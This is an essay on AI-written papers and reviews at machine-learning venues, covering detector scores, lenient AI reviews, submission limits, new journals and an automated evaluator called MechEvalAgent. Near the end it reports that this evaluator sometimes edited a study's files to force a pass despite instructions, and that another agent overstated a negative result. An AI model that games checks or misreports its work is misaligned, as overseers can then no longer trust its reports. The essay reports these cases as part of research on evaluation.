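Before reviewing began, the workshop's chairs ran two automated checks. One flagged abstracts that the detector scored as heavily AI-generated, and the other looked for references to papers that don't exist. One of the chairs then read every flagged paper. They desk-rejected only the 59 papers (7.4%) with an incomprehensible abstract or egregious fabricated citations.

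Some other venues relied on detectors more than this, and some relied on them less. In its position paper track, for papers that argue for a point of view, NeurIPS (2026) required authors to write the text themselves and use AI only for light editing. It desk-rejected 178 of the track's submissions (18.4%), 77 of them on the detector's score alone. For another 123 submissions, it gave authors a chance to prove that they had followed the rule. Because detectors can be wrong, ICLR decided for its 2026 conference to act only if an area chair or senior area chair found concrete evidence.

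The workshop rejected 59 submissions for faults that a person could confirm, such as citing papers that don't exist or having an abstract that makes no sense. Such an abstract wastes reviewers' time whether a person or an AI wrote it. Reviewers still often complained about having to read low-effort AI-generated papers.

### What the detector measures

The detector, Pangram, splits a text into windows and estimates the probability that each one contains AI-generated text. It flags a window if the probability is above 0.75, and a paper's score is the percentage of windows flagged. The chairs took this method from NeurIPS's analysis of its position papers. They scored each written field of a review the same way, but a field usually has only one or two windows, so the scores for reviews are coarse.

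By default, a window has about 250 to 350 words. A 6,000-word paper would have about 20, and if Pangram flagged five, the score would be 25%. A score of 100% means that every window seems to contain AI-generated text, but a person may still have written many of the sentences. Scores also depend heavily on window size. NeurIPS found that 42.7% of its position papers scored at least 90% with the default windows, but only 12.7% did with windows of about 100 words. Scores are therefore useful mainly for comparing texts checked with the same procedure.

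False alarms are probably rare. NeurIPS ran the detector on 159 papers from the 2022 meeting of FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, held before ChatGPT existed. None scored as high as 50%. NeurIPS also cites audits that put the false positive rate below 0.1%. At that rate, the detector would wrongly flag fewer than one of the workshop's 801 papers on average. *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025) gives a lower rate of 1 in 10,000, but Emi writes for Pangram, which sells the detector and let the workshop's chairs use it for free.

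It is less clear how the detector treats text that a person and a model wrote together. NeurIPS took ten passages from the FAccT papers and had a language model edit, rewrite or replace them. Pangram flagged none of the passages that the model had only proofread or lightly edited, but it flagged those the model had written from a one-sentence plan. It never flagged a passage in which the model had written the last 20% or less. These results are reassuring for authors who use AI to correct their English, but ten passages are too few to rule out occasional mistakes.

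Even a perfect detector of AI-written text would not show who did the research. Suppose one researcher spends six months tracing a circuit, then has a model turn her notes into a paper. Another has an agent choose the question, run the patching experiments and draft the paper, which he then rewrites in his own words. Pangram would flag the first paper and pass the second. The chairs acknowledge that their scores measure AI use only in the writing, not in the rest of the project.

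### Which papers had the most AI-written text

Over 90% of the papers chosen as spotlights had less than a quarter of their text flagged. Rejected and desk-rejected papers had the most flagged text, with the other categories in between. Heavily flagged papers were much less likely to be accepted.

This is partly circular for desk-rejected papers, because the detector helped select them. The pattern among the rest has at least two plausible explanations. Authors who leave the writing to a model may also be careless about the experiments, or reviewers may mark down prose that sounds like a chatbot even when the experiments are good. Emi found the same pattern at ICLR, where papers with more AI-generated text got lower scores, but his data can't distinguish between the explanations either. To tell them apart, organizers could ask people to rewrite some of the flagged papers without changing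 the content, then send the two versions to different reviewers.

The chairs wanted to print some of the highest-scoring abstracts so that readers could judge them, but nearly all the authors they asked refused. Readers therefore have to rely on the chairs' judgment that these abstracts were hard to understand. The chairs know the field and read hundreds of abstracts, so their judgment is some evidence, but they had also seen the detector's results for some of the abstracts, which may have influenced them.

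### AI-written reviews

Pangram classified almost every review from the Vienna workshop as human-written. At the Seoul workshop, it flagged at least one window of text as AI-written in half of the reviews, and it flagged 17% of reviews throughout. Emi found a similar share at ICLR 2026, where 21% of reviews, or 15,899, were fully AI-generated. He used a different Pangram model, so the four-point difference means little. Specialist reviewers don't seem to have been much more reluctant than general ones to use AI to write their reviews.

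AI-written reviews weaken the main argument for a specialist workshop, which is that its reviewers have done this kind of research themselves. If a reviewer pastes the paper into a chatbot and submits the answer, the reviewer's own research experience makes no difference. Some reviewers may have reached their own judgment and used a model only to write it up. If so, AI-written reviews should be about as generous as reviews written without AI.

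AI-written reviews were more generous than human-written ones, at least to AI-written papers. The chairs compared reviews in which every window of text looked human-written with reviews in which every window looked AI-generated, and left out the ambiguous ones. On papers with at least 75% of their text confidently classified as AI-generated, the AI-written reviews gave an average recommendation of 3.82 and the human-written ones gave 3.08.

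That difference of 0.74 points could arise if the AI-written reviews happened to be of better papers. To rule this out, the chairs compared AI-written and human-written reviews of the same paper, using 24 heavily AI-written papers that had received at least one of each. The gap was larger, at 1.38 points, and the AI-written reviews were also more favorable on all four component ratings. If this gap is typical, replacing one human-written review with an AI-written one would raise the average score of a paper with three reviews by 0.46 points, which could decide a close case.

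Twenty-four papers give only a rough estimate. The uncertainty depends on how much the gap varied from one paper to another. If its standard deviation was 1.5 points (a guess), the standard error is

$$\frac{1.5}{\sqrt{24}} \approx 0.31$$

and the true average gap probably lies somewhere between 0.8 and 2.0 points. The direction of the effect would then be fairly secure, but its size would not.

Selection is a bigger problem than sample size, because nobody randomly assigned reviewers to use AI or not. A reviewer with no time to read a paper may be more likely both to hand the review to a chatbot and to give a safe, friendly score. Human reviewers who suspected a model had written the paper may also have marked it down out of annoyance. Comparing reviews of the same paper controls for differences between papers, but not for these differences between reviewers.

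A gap on AI-written papers also doesn't show that language models prefer their own style. Emi found that AI-written reviews at ICLR gave higher scores in general, and suggests that models tend to flatter. A test for preference has to subtract the gap on human-written papers. If AI-written reviews score those papers 1.4 points higher too, the models are just lenient. A preference for AI-written text becomes more likely if the two kinds of review agree on human-written papers.

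According to Emi, AI-written reviews often include requests for slightly different ablations (tests that remove part of a method), a larger test set or more examples. The flaws that mattered most in earlier interpretability papers were different, such as a rival explanation that fits the same data. But a good language model might well suggest a random baseline, perhaps more reliably than a tired volunteer would. Someone could check the workshop's records to see whether the AI-written reviews included such points, but the chairs measured only the reviews' style and scores.

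ICML's main conference responded to AI-written reviews by rejecting the reviewers' own submissions. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik et al., 2026) reports that it desk-rejected 497 papers because 506 reciprocal reviewers, who review in connection with a submission of their own, had broken its rules on using language models. A workshop that relies on volunteer reviewers has less power to penalize them.

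### Was the acceptance rate 25% or 44%?

Public remarks about the Seoul workshop included two different acceptance rates. One was under 25%, based on about 200 poster places, and the other was 44%, quoted from the email that notified authors of the decisions.

Both figures could be right. ICML had given the workshop a fixed number of in-person poster places, roughly 200. The chairs didn't want to reject papers for lack of room if area chairs considered them good enough, so they accepted them as virtual posters. The lower figure may count only the papers with a place in Seoul, and the higher one may count all accepted papers. The number of papers also depends on whether the denominator of the 44% includes the 59 desk rejections.

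| What counts as accepted | Papers | Share of all 801 | Share of the 742 that went to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-person places only | About 200 | 25% | 27% |
| All accepted papers, if 44% is a share of 801 | About 352 | 44% | 47% |
| All accepted papers, if 44% is a share of 742 | About 326 | 41% | 44% |

If this explanation is right, between 125 and 150 papers were virtual posters. The explanation fits the numbers well, but it is an inference from the two public remarks and the chairs' description of the poster places.

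ICML (2026) reports accepting 6,552 of 24,661 main-track submissions, or 26.6%. The workshop's lower figure is slightly below this, but it depends on the number of poster places, so 44% is a better guide to the reviewers' standard. Even that is a poor measure of rigor. If reviewers accept 60 of 100 serious papers and then reject another 60 incoherent ones, the acceptance rate falls from 60% to 37.5% without any change in the standard. The workshop's rate was about 65% in Vienna, and some of the decline since then may be due to incoherent submissions.

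### Papers that ICML had already accepted

The workshop's acceptance rate is also hard to interpret because some submissions may have already passed ICML's main-track review. A workshop that takes such papers is partly a showcase. This is useful for specialists because a conference with over 20,000 attendees spreads the papers on one topic across many sessions, and the workshop brings them together on a single day.

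Giving places to papers from the main track left fewer for unpublished work. If a main-track paper got one of the 200 places, its authors could present it twice in a week, while another group got only a virtual poster. A student with a careful replication and no other venue would have gained more from the place. The organizers could have avoided this by limiting main-track papers to virtual posters or a separate session.

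The overlap also offers a way to measure what specialist reviewers add, because every paper that went through both processes has one set of reviews from ICML's general pool and another from the workshop's. If the workshop's reviewers often pointed out missing controls that ICML's had overlooked, that would be direct evidence for the complaint that general reviewers don't know the field. The comparison would include only papers that ICML's reviewers liked, and authors might have fixed some faults between the two reviews, but it would still be better evidence than the anecdotes both sides now rely on.

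### Does the field need its own conference?

The chairs point out that two more doublings would bring the workshop to about 3,200 submissions, roughly as many as ICLR received in 2022. This makes a separate conference for mechanistic interpretability seem more plausible than it did in Vienna.

Unlike a workshop, a conference wouldn't depend on another conference for rooms and poster places, or have to apply again each time. Its papers would count as formally published. It could give authors time to respond and revise, whereas the Seoul workshop planned only 35 days between the deadline and the decisions. It could also explicitly welcome replications and critiques, as the San Diego workshop did, and offer their authors a publication that hiring committees recognize.

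The low acceptance rate is a weaker argument than it seems. If the virtual posters explain the gap between the two figures, the workshop lacked floor space, but its organizers did not have to reject papers they thought were good enough.

The 801 submissions also overstate the demand for a conference. A conference with published proceedings would normally have to refuse papers already accepted at ICML or under review at NeurIPS, and many authors would choose the better-known venue. It would probably also attract more AI-written papers than the workshop did, because a formal publication is worth more than a workshop paper to someone who submits in bulk. One reader of the chairs' analysis proposed a separate venue for AI-assisted safety research, so that its authors wouldn't add to the load on other venues.

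Founding a conference doesn't create reviewers either. At three reviews per paper, the 742 papers that went to review needed 2,226 reviews. ICLR argues that a fast-growing field has many more newcomers than experts, and may not have enough qualified people to read everything. The same experts would review for the new conference, and some would presumably stop reviewing interpretability papers for NeurIPS and ICML, leaving the general reviewers there with less help from experts.

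The most serious objection to a separate conference is that it would isolate the community, which Casper, Saphra and Wiegreffe had already faulted for overlooking earlier work. Researchers could more easily publish for an audience that shares their assumptions, and a probing expert or a statistician would be less likely to come across the work by chance. BlackboxNLP also already offers formal proceedings for work on language models. An archival track at the existing workshop would meet the main need with much less effort, and would show how many authors are willing to give up a chance at NeurIPS to publish there.

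### Naming the authors of rejected papers

Arditi, Arcuschin and Lee believe that authors should know what is in their papers and be able to defend it. They don't object to AI assistance as such, and they think AI-generated research may become worth reading even without a person involved. They propose keeping review double-blind but publishing every submission afterwards with its authors' names, including the rejected ones. Most venues publish only accepted papers, so someone who submits six incoherent papers loses nothing if reviewers reject them all.

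ICLR has done this since it began reviewing in public, and its chairs defend the policy on similar grounds, writing that people who ask others to spend time on a paper should be willing to be associated with it whatever the outcome. But ICLR's experience is a reason to doubt that naming authors deters many of them. Emi found that 9% of submissions to ICLR 2026 were more than half AI-generated, including several hundred that were entirely AI-generated, although the authors knew their names would become public. For 2027, ICLR added limits on the number of submissions. No author may appear on more than 20 papers, and authors may submit only one paper that has no author qualified to review. (TMLR, a journal, now has annual quotas as well.) ICLR might have received even more such papers without its policy, but its chairs evidently didn't consider naming authors sufficient.

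A public rejection matters most to people who have a reputation to lose or expect to need one. An incoherent paper would embarrass an established researcher, and a doctoral student might worry about future employers seeing it. Someone who wants one publication for their CV and plans to leave the field has less reason to care.

The proposal would also harm honest authors. The NeurIPS experiments suggest that rejection is often bad luck, but a reader who sees a rejection next to a student's name may not know that. Researchers who write critiques have particular reason to worry. A junior researcher can now anonymously submit a paper attacking a senior colleague's method and drop the matter if reviewers reject it, but under the proposal the colleague would learn who wrote it.

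Publishing rejected papers with their authors' names would also create a problem for those still under review at NeurIPS. The workshop welcomes such papers and announces its decisions in June, months before NeurIPS does. If it published the rejected ones then, any NeurIPS reviewer who came across one would learn who wrote it and that specialists had turned it down. NeurIPS allows named preprints, but authors choose whether to post them. The workshop could avoid the problem by waiting until NeurIPS had finished its review process.

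The chairs also suggest that venues could publish the results of automated checks, such as detection scores and warnings about invented references. Any reader can confirm that a reference is invented, but a published detection score would permanently mark people who had used a model to write up sound work. This includes people who find English difficult, and the chairs think writing assistance is especially useful for them.

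Publishing rejected papers would have a benefit unrelated to AI, because researchers could count how many replications, critiques and negative results a venue turns down, and read the reasons. ICLR's records already allow this for its main track. Researchers would need only the papers and reviews for this, so a workshop could leave out the names.

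## Journals and policies that separate correctness from significance

Reviewers at NeurIPS and ICML judge whether a paper is sound and whether it matters, then combine both in one overall score. *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), a journal that takes submissions all year, decides mainly on whether a paper is sound. ICLR's organizers now also distinguish soundness from significance when they explain their rules. A new journal for AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems act in line with human values, lists correctness as one of three separate criteria.

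### TMLR's two questions

Under TMLR's *Acceptance Criteria*, a paper needs a positive answer to two questions:

1. Does accurate and convincing evidence support the claims?
2. Would some of the journal's readers be interested in the findings, and does the paper communicate them clearly?

The most important question is whether the evidence supports the claims. If it doesn't, the authors can run more experiments or narrow the claims. A critical reviewer of the indirect object identification (IOI) paper prompted the second kind of change, a more careful definition of the task.

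TMLR set a low bar for the second question, whether anyone would be interested in the paper. Reviewers who are unsure should assume that someone would be. They must not reject a paper for lacking a new method or failing to beat the best benchmark result. In TMLR's example, a class project that reruns a published paper's experiments without drawing a general lesson could fail, while a report that systematically tests a published method's robustness could pass.

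TMLR's *Submission Guidelines and Editorial Policies* tell reviewers to accept papers that meet the journal's criteria, even if the contribution is modest. But the guidelines exclude papers that only re-implement an idea someone has already reproduced. The first careful replication of the IOI circuit in another model would probably qualify, but not a fifth that added nothing.

These rules would help with Bowers's complaint that reviewers accept a refutation and then also ask for a solution. If a paper claims only that a method fails, a TMLR reviewer has to ask whether the evidence supports that claim. The reviewer could still vote against the paper for lack of interest, but would have to argue that no group of readers could learn from it.

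The requirement to communicate clearly seems recent, since the submission guidelines still list the second question without it. TMLR adds that a paper written entirely by current AI systems, with little human involvement, is unlikely to meet this criterion.

### A survey with 29 authors

TMLR published the survey *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, by Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, in September 2025. Its 29 authors include people from both sides of earlier disputes, such as Nanda and Geiger on patching and Chughtai and Biderman on group operations, as well as Casper, who had accused the community of reinventing old ideas. Reviewers can check claims in the survey against the literature, such as the claim that current ways of breaking a network into parts lack solid theoretical foundations.

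A submission to TMLR first goes to an action editor, whose role is similar to an area chair's. The editor can reject it immediately for several reasons, including a lack of reviewers with the necessary expertise. Otherwise, the editor assigns at least three reviewers and the paper becomes public. Outsiders can volunteer to review it if the editor agrees.

TMLR reviewers can't see one another's reviews until all of them are in. On the form in *Guidelines for reviewers*, they answer yes or no to each acceptance question, explain their answers, and list requested changes. Authors can revise the paper during the discussion. The editor then accepts it, rejects it, or accepts it on condition that the authors make specified minor revisions, which the editor checks before publication. NeurIPS bases its decision on the original submission.

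Finding independent experts to review the survey must have been difficult. TMLR treats anyone who has worked with an author in the past three years as having a conflict of interest, and it asks authors to list the institutions they have conflicts with. The survey's 29 authors came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, MIT and more than a dozen other organizations. Many of the obvious reviewers were probably authors themselves, or their colleagues or recent collaborators.

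The reviews are public on OpenReview, and the survey's first page links to them. TMLR also keeps rejected papers public, but their authors stay anonymous unless they choose to reveal their names. Anonymity avoids the harm to honest authors that the Seoul workshop chairs' proposal would risk.

Authors who change a paper after TMLR publishes it should document significant changes in a labelled section, and the revision history stays visible. TMLR's editors can retract a paper if its findings are wrong, even because of an honest mistake, whereas nobody outside Anthropic can retract an article on the Transformer Circuits Thread.

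### Two papers alone or nine with eight coauthors

TMLR has also faced the surge in submissions. According to a comment under Arditi, Arcuschin and Lee (2026), *An analysis of AI-generated content at the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop*, single-author papers at TMLR increased 13-fold in one year. TMLR now gives every author an annual budget.

Most limits on submissions charge each coauthor for a whole paper. Shah, in *How Many Submissions May an Author Make?*, objects that this treats a paper by one person and a large collaboration the same. His basic rule divides the charge by a harmonic number, which for nine authors is

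$$H_9 = 1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\dots+\tfrac19 \approx 2.83$$

Under that rule, someone allowed two single-author papers could instead join five papers with nine authors each, since 2 × 2.83 is about 5.7. TMLR uses a more generous version that allows nine such papers.

A single-author paper uses half of its author's budget, and a nine-author paper uses a ninth of each author's budget. A researcher who submits one paper alone can therefore still submit four nine-author papers, but not five. Desk-rejected papers count too, and every author on a paper must have enough budget left. Reviewers and action editors get twice the budget, which allows four single-author papers or 18 nine-author papers.

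When a paper has more authors, each one uses less of their submission budget, but the total used is higher. A
 paper with nine authors uses the equivalent of one full budget, while a solo paper uses half. Somebody working alone can still submit two careful replications a year, but can't submit a paper a week generated by an AI agent.

### What ICLR changed for 2027

The ICLR organizers, explaining their 2027 rules, distinguish two independent questions about a paper. The first is correctness, or whether the main claims come with convincing evidence. They consider this mostly objective, though verifying it can take a huge amount of work. The second is significance, or whether the finding is new, unexpected and important. They consider this entirely subjective, and write that research communities are defined by their shared taste in problems and solutions.

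ICLR's new rules limit each author to 20 submissions, only one of which can lack a qualified reviewer among its authors. The rules don't create separate decisions for correctness and significance, and ICLR still wants reviewers to spend their time on work that is likely to have an impact. A replication that confirms a known circuit may be correct, but its result is not very surprising.

The limit of 20 will affect few people directly, since fewer than 0.2% of authors exceeded it at the 2026 conference and none of them had more than 20 papers accepted. The limit of one matters more, because about 40% of the 2026 papers without a qualified reviewer had authors who had submitted several such papers. ICLR desk-rejected a quarter of all the papers without a qualified reviewer.

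ICLR defines new authors as people who have never published at a major conference in machine learning or a neighboring field. That would include an interpretability researcher who has published only on forums and at non-archival workshops. Such a researcher can avoid the limit by finding an established coauthor. The organizers admit that this gives established researchers an incentive to lend their names to work they didn't do, and they ask people to report such cases. They also concede that the rules will hurt some junior researchers who have several good papers to resubmit after poor reviews.

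The rules may give reviewers more time for each paper, but ICLR doesn't require them to spend it checking whether the paper's claims hold up.

### The Alignment Journal

The Alignment Journal was announced in early 2026 as a venue for work that needs closer checking than a blog post gets but doesn't suit a machine learning conference. It aimed to open submissions in April at the earliest. In September, it was still accepting submissions only by invitation and planned to open to everyone in October. It had not yet announced any published articles.

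The journal has three main criteria. *Correctness* means that the claims deserve belief and that serious caveats appear prominently, in the abstract if necessary. *Insight* means that the article advances a principled understanding of intelligent systems. *Value* means that the article should be the most valuable thing for at least some alignment researchers to read now. This last criterion is much harder to meet than TMLR's question about interest, and the editors direct papers to other venues if they could merely be useful to someone at some time. An article doesn't have to be strictly new, because the journal also accepts good syntheses.

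Much of mechanistic interpretability falls outside the journal's scope. The editors want claims that would still matter if a particular model or dataset disappeared. They will decline, without review, interpretability papers that report findings about a model but make no formal claim about what such findings can establish. The IOI paper would probably fail this test because its main result is a circuit in GPT-2 small. Tanyel and Ayvaz's proof about how the effects of patches add up would fit better.

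The journal welcomes negative results, including refutations of published results and attempts at formalization that failed for a clear reason. When a reader of the founders' first announcement asked about replications, one founder replied that they did not yet plan to support replications of empirical work, partly to keep the initial scope narrow. The journal may therefore suit a counterexample to an interpretability method, but not a routine check of a previously reported circuit.

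### Finding and paying reviewers

In April, the Alignment Journal published tentative plans to announce papers under review and let researchers nominate themselves as reviewers. Editors would still judge the volunteers' expertise, and would usually invite at most one reviewer the authors had suggested. Language models would suggest other reviewers. Ordinary matching software relies heavily on who cites whom, so it can miss the link between two groups that study the same thing under different names. The editors hope a language model could find that link, which would be useful in a field where circuit researchers and probing experts have often failed to cite each other.

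The journal also plans to pay. One proposed scale is $100 plus $20 a page, doubled for an excellent review, with $100 for each week before a four-week deadline and $300 for writing a public summary. For a 20-page paper, the base pay is $500:

| Review | Calculation | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, one week early | $500 + $100 | $600 |
| Excellent, two weeks early, with the summary | 2 × $500 + $200 + $300 | $1,500 |

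The organizers think about $3,000 a paper is reasonable. At that price, reviewing the 742 papers that went to reviewers at the Seoul workshop would have cost about $2.2 million, so the scheme suits a small journal with donors. It also can't reward everyone, because some government employees and foreign students may not accept the money. The organizers tried a smaller scheme at ODYSSEY, a 2025 conference. First reports arrived promptly, but replies after the conference were slow, perhaps because the payments didn't depend on them.

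The public summary, called a reviewer abstract, appears with the authors' abstract and describes the paper's strengths, its weaknesses and who should read it. Authors who can't agree to its wording may withdraw the paper. At ODYSSEY, an anonymous reviewer wrote one for a paper that studied when random neural networks behave like random functions and proposed a goal for mechanistic interpretability. The reviewer called the main result "a fairly straightforward extension of known results, but one that is nonetheless useful". A conference score would have combined that judgment with one about correctness, and readers would have seen only that the paper was accepted.

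The Alignment Journal lets reviewers and authors use AI freely. It is also developing a tool that checks submissions before review, looking only for errors an editor can confirm by reading a passage or two. Reviewers would see an AI-written report only after submitting their own, so that it doesn't influence their first judgment.

The journal's organizers point to a trial at AAAI, a large AI conference, as the best field evidence so far. AAAI gave each of 22,977 submissions one AI review without a score. In 5,834 survey responses, participants rated these reviews above human ones on six of nine measures, with the largest lead in finding technical errors. The most common complaint was that the AI judged novelty and significance poorly. The survey was voluntary, and authors were more favorable than committee members, so the ratings may overstate the quality of the AI reviews. Even so, AI seems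 more useful for checking correctness than for judging importance.

### An agent that reruns the experiments

None of these venues requires reviewers to run a paper's code. Chenhao Tan of the University of Chicago thinks an AI agent could do it. Tan's *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) presented an early version of a system called MechEvalAgent. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026), a preprint Tan co-wrote, reports the first systematic test of MechEvalAgent.

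MechEvalAgent reads a study's plan, report, code and data, then works through yes-or-no checklists on three subjects:

- *Coherence:* whether the code carries out the plan and the results support the conclusions.
- *Reproducibility:* whether the code runs, and whether a second agent gets the same results without seeing the report.
- *Generalizability:* whether the finding holds for another model or for new data, and whether the method works on a related task.

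Bai and colleagues tested it on 30 studies, ten written by people and 20 produced by AI agents. Half of the agents' studies repeated published research, and the other half answered open questions. More than 90% of the studies failed at least one reproducibility check, and 80% failed at least one coherence check.

Some failures were serious. One agent repeated the IOI study and found a circuit that kept −4.2% of the model's performance, meaning that it slightly preferred the wrong name, yet the agent concluded that the result "strongly supports" the hypothesis. Another agent reported a correlation of 0.66 for a circuit that completes acronyms. MechEvalAgent got 0.72 and flagged the difference, which Bai and colleagues traced to the original code's use of only the first 20 examples. The higher figure is better for the circuit, but the report didn't mention that the lower one came from a subset.

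Human experts applied the same checklists and took 2.2 hours per study on average. MechEvalAgent usually took less than 30 minutes to evaluate a study by an AI agent and about an hour to evaluate one by people. It agreed with the experts on more than 80% of judgments. It found 67 of the 87 problems that the experts found and reported 51 others. Versions that couldn't run the code agreed with the experts only about 45% of the time.

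The 51 extra problems are harder to interpret than the preprint suggests. The experts were three of its authors, and each study had only one judge. They rated the agent's assessments above 4.7 out of 5, but they rated only the first of three runs, whereas a study failed a check if any run failed it. Some disagreements were about definitions, such as whether copying a block of code to use it on new inputs is redundant. If the experts' list were complete, only 67 of the agent's 118 reports (57%) would be correct. The true figure is presumably higher, because people overlook things, but the experiment can't establish by how much.

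In early runs, the agent also sometimes edited the study's files to justify a pass, although its instructions forbade this. Stricter instructions and access limits mostly stopped the edits. Tan said in his talk that nobody yet knows how to evaluate such an evaluator.

Even a reliable version wouldn't settle disputes over what reproducible results mean, such as the one about group operations. The generalizability checks might have helped with modular addition, but only if someone had thought to test a network with constant attention.

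### Minor results and careers

The usual objection to dropping a novelty test is that a venue will fill with correct papers that few people need. The *2024 TMLR Annual Report* (Cho, Kamath and colleagues, 2024) reports over 908 papers published that year, up from 550 in 2023, and about 150 submissions a month. That is roughly one publication for every two submissions, a much higher share than at the main conferences, though TMLR still turned away many papers. The ratio is approximate because publication lags behind submission.

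Some minor results are useful. So far, only a handful of examples suggest that the layer identified by causal tracing depends on the prompt's wording. Repeating the test on a thousand facts would require no new method and might not produce a surprising result, but anyone who uses causal tracing would want to know whether the wording generally matters.

The objection that these policies could hurt researchers' careers is harder to dismiss. ICLR's organizers write that institutions use publication as an early sign of quality when they award jobs, tenure and grants. A hiring committee that doesn't read the papers learns less from an acceptance that certifies only that the claims are sound and of interest to someone. A junior researcher may therefore prefer to send a careful replication to a conference, even if reviewers there are more likely to reject it.

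TMLR awards certifications separately from acceptance. A Featured Certification marks a paper that would probably have earned a talk or spotlight at a top conference. A Reproducibility Certification is for replications that add substantial analysis or new baselines. Another certification lets authors present their paper at NeurIPS, ICLR or ICML, if the reviewers and editor consider it suitable.

Certifications bring significance back into the process, but a paper that gets none is still published. The drawback is that editors then control much of the prestige. The Alignment Journal's organizers, who plan similar awards, acknowledge that these choices are less transparent than acceptance decisions and harder to appeal. How much certifications help with hiring is also unclear, since TMLR's policies contain no evidence of how hiring committees treat them.
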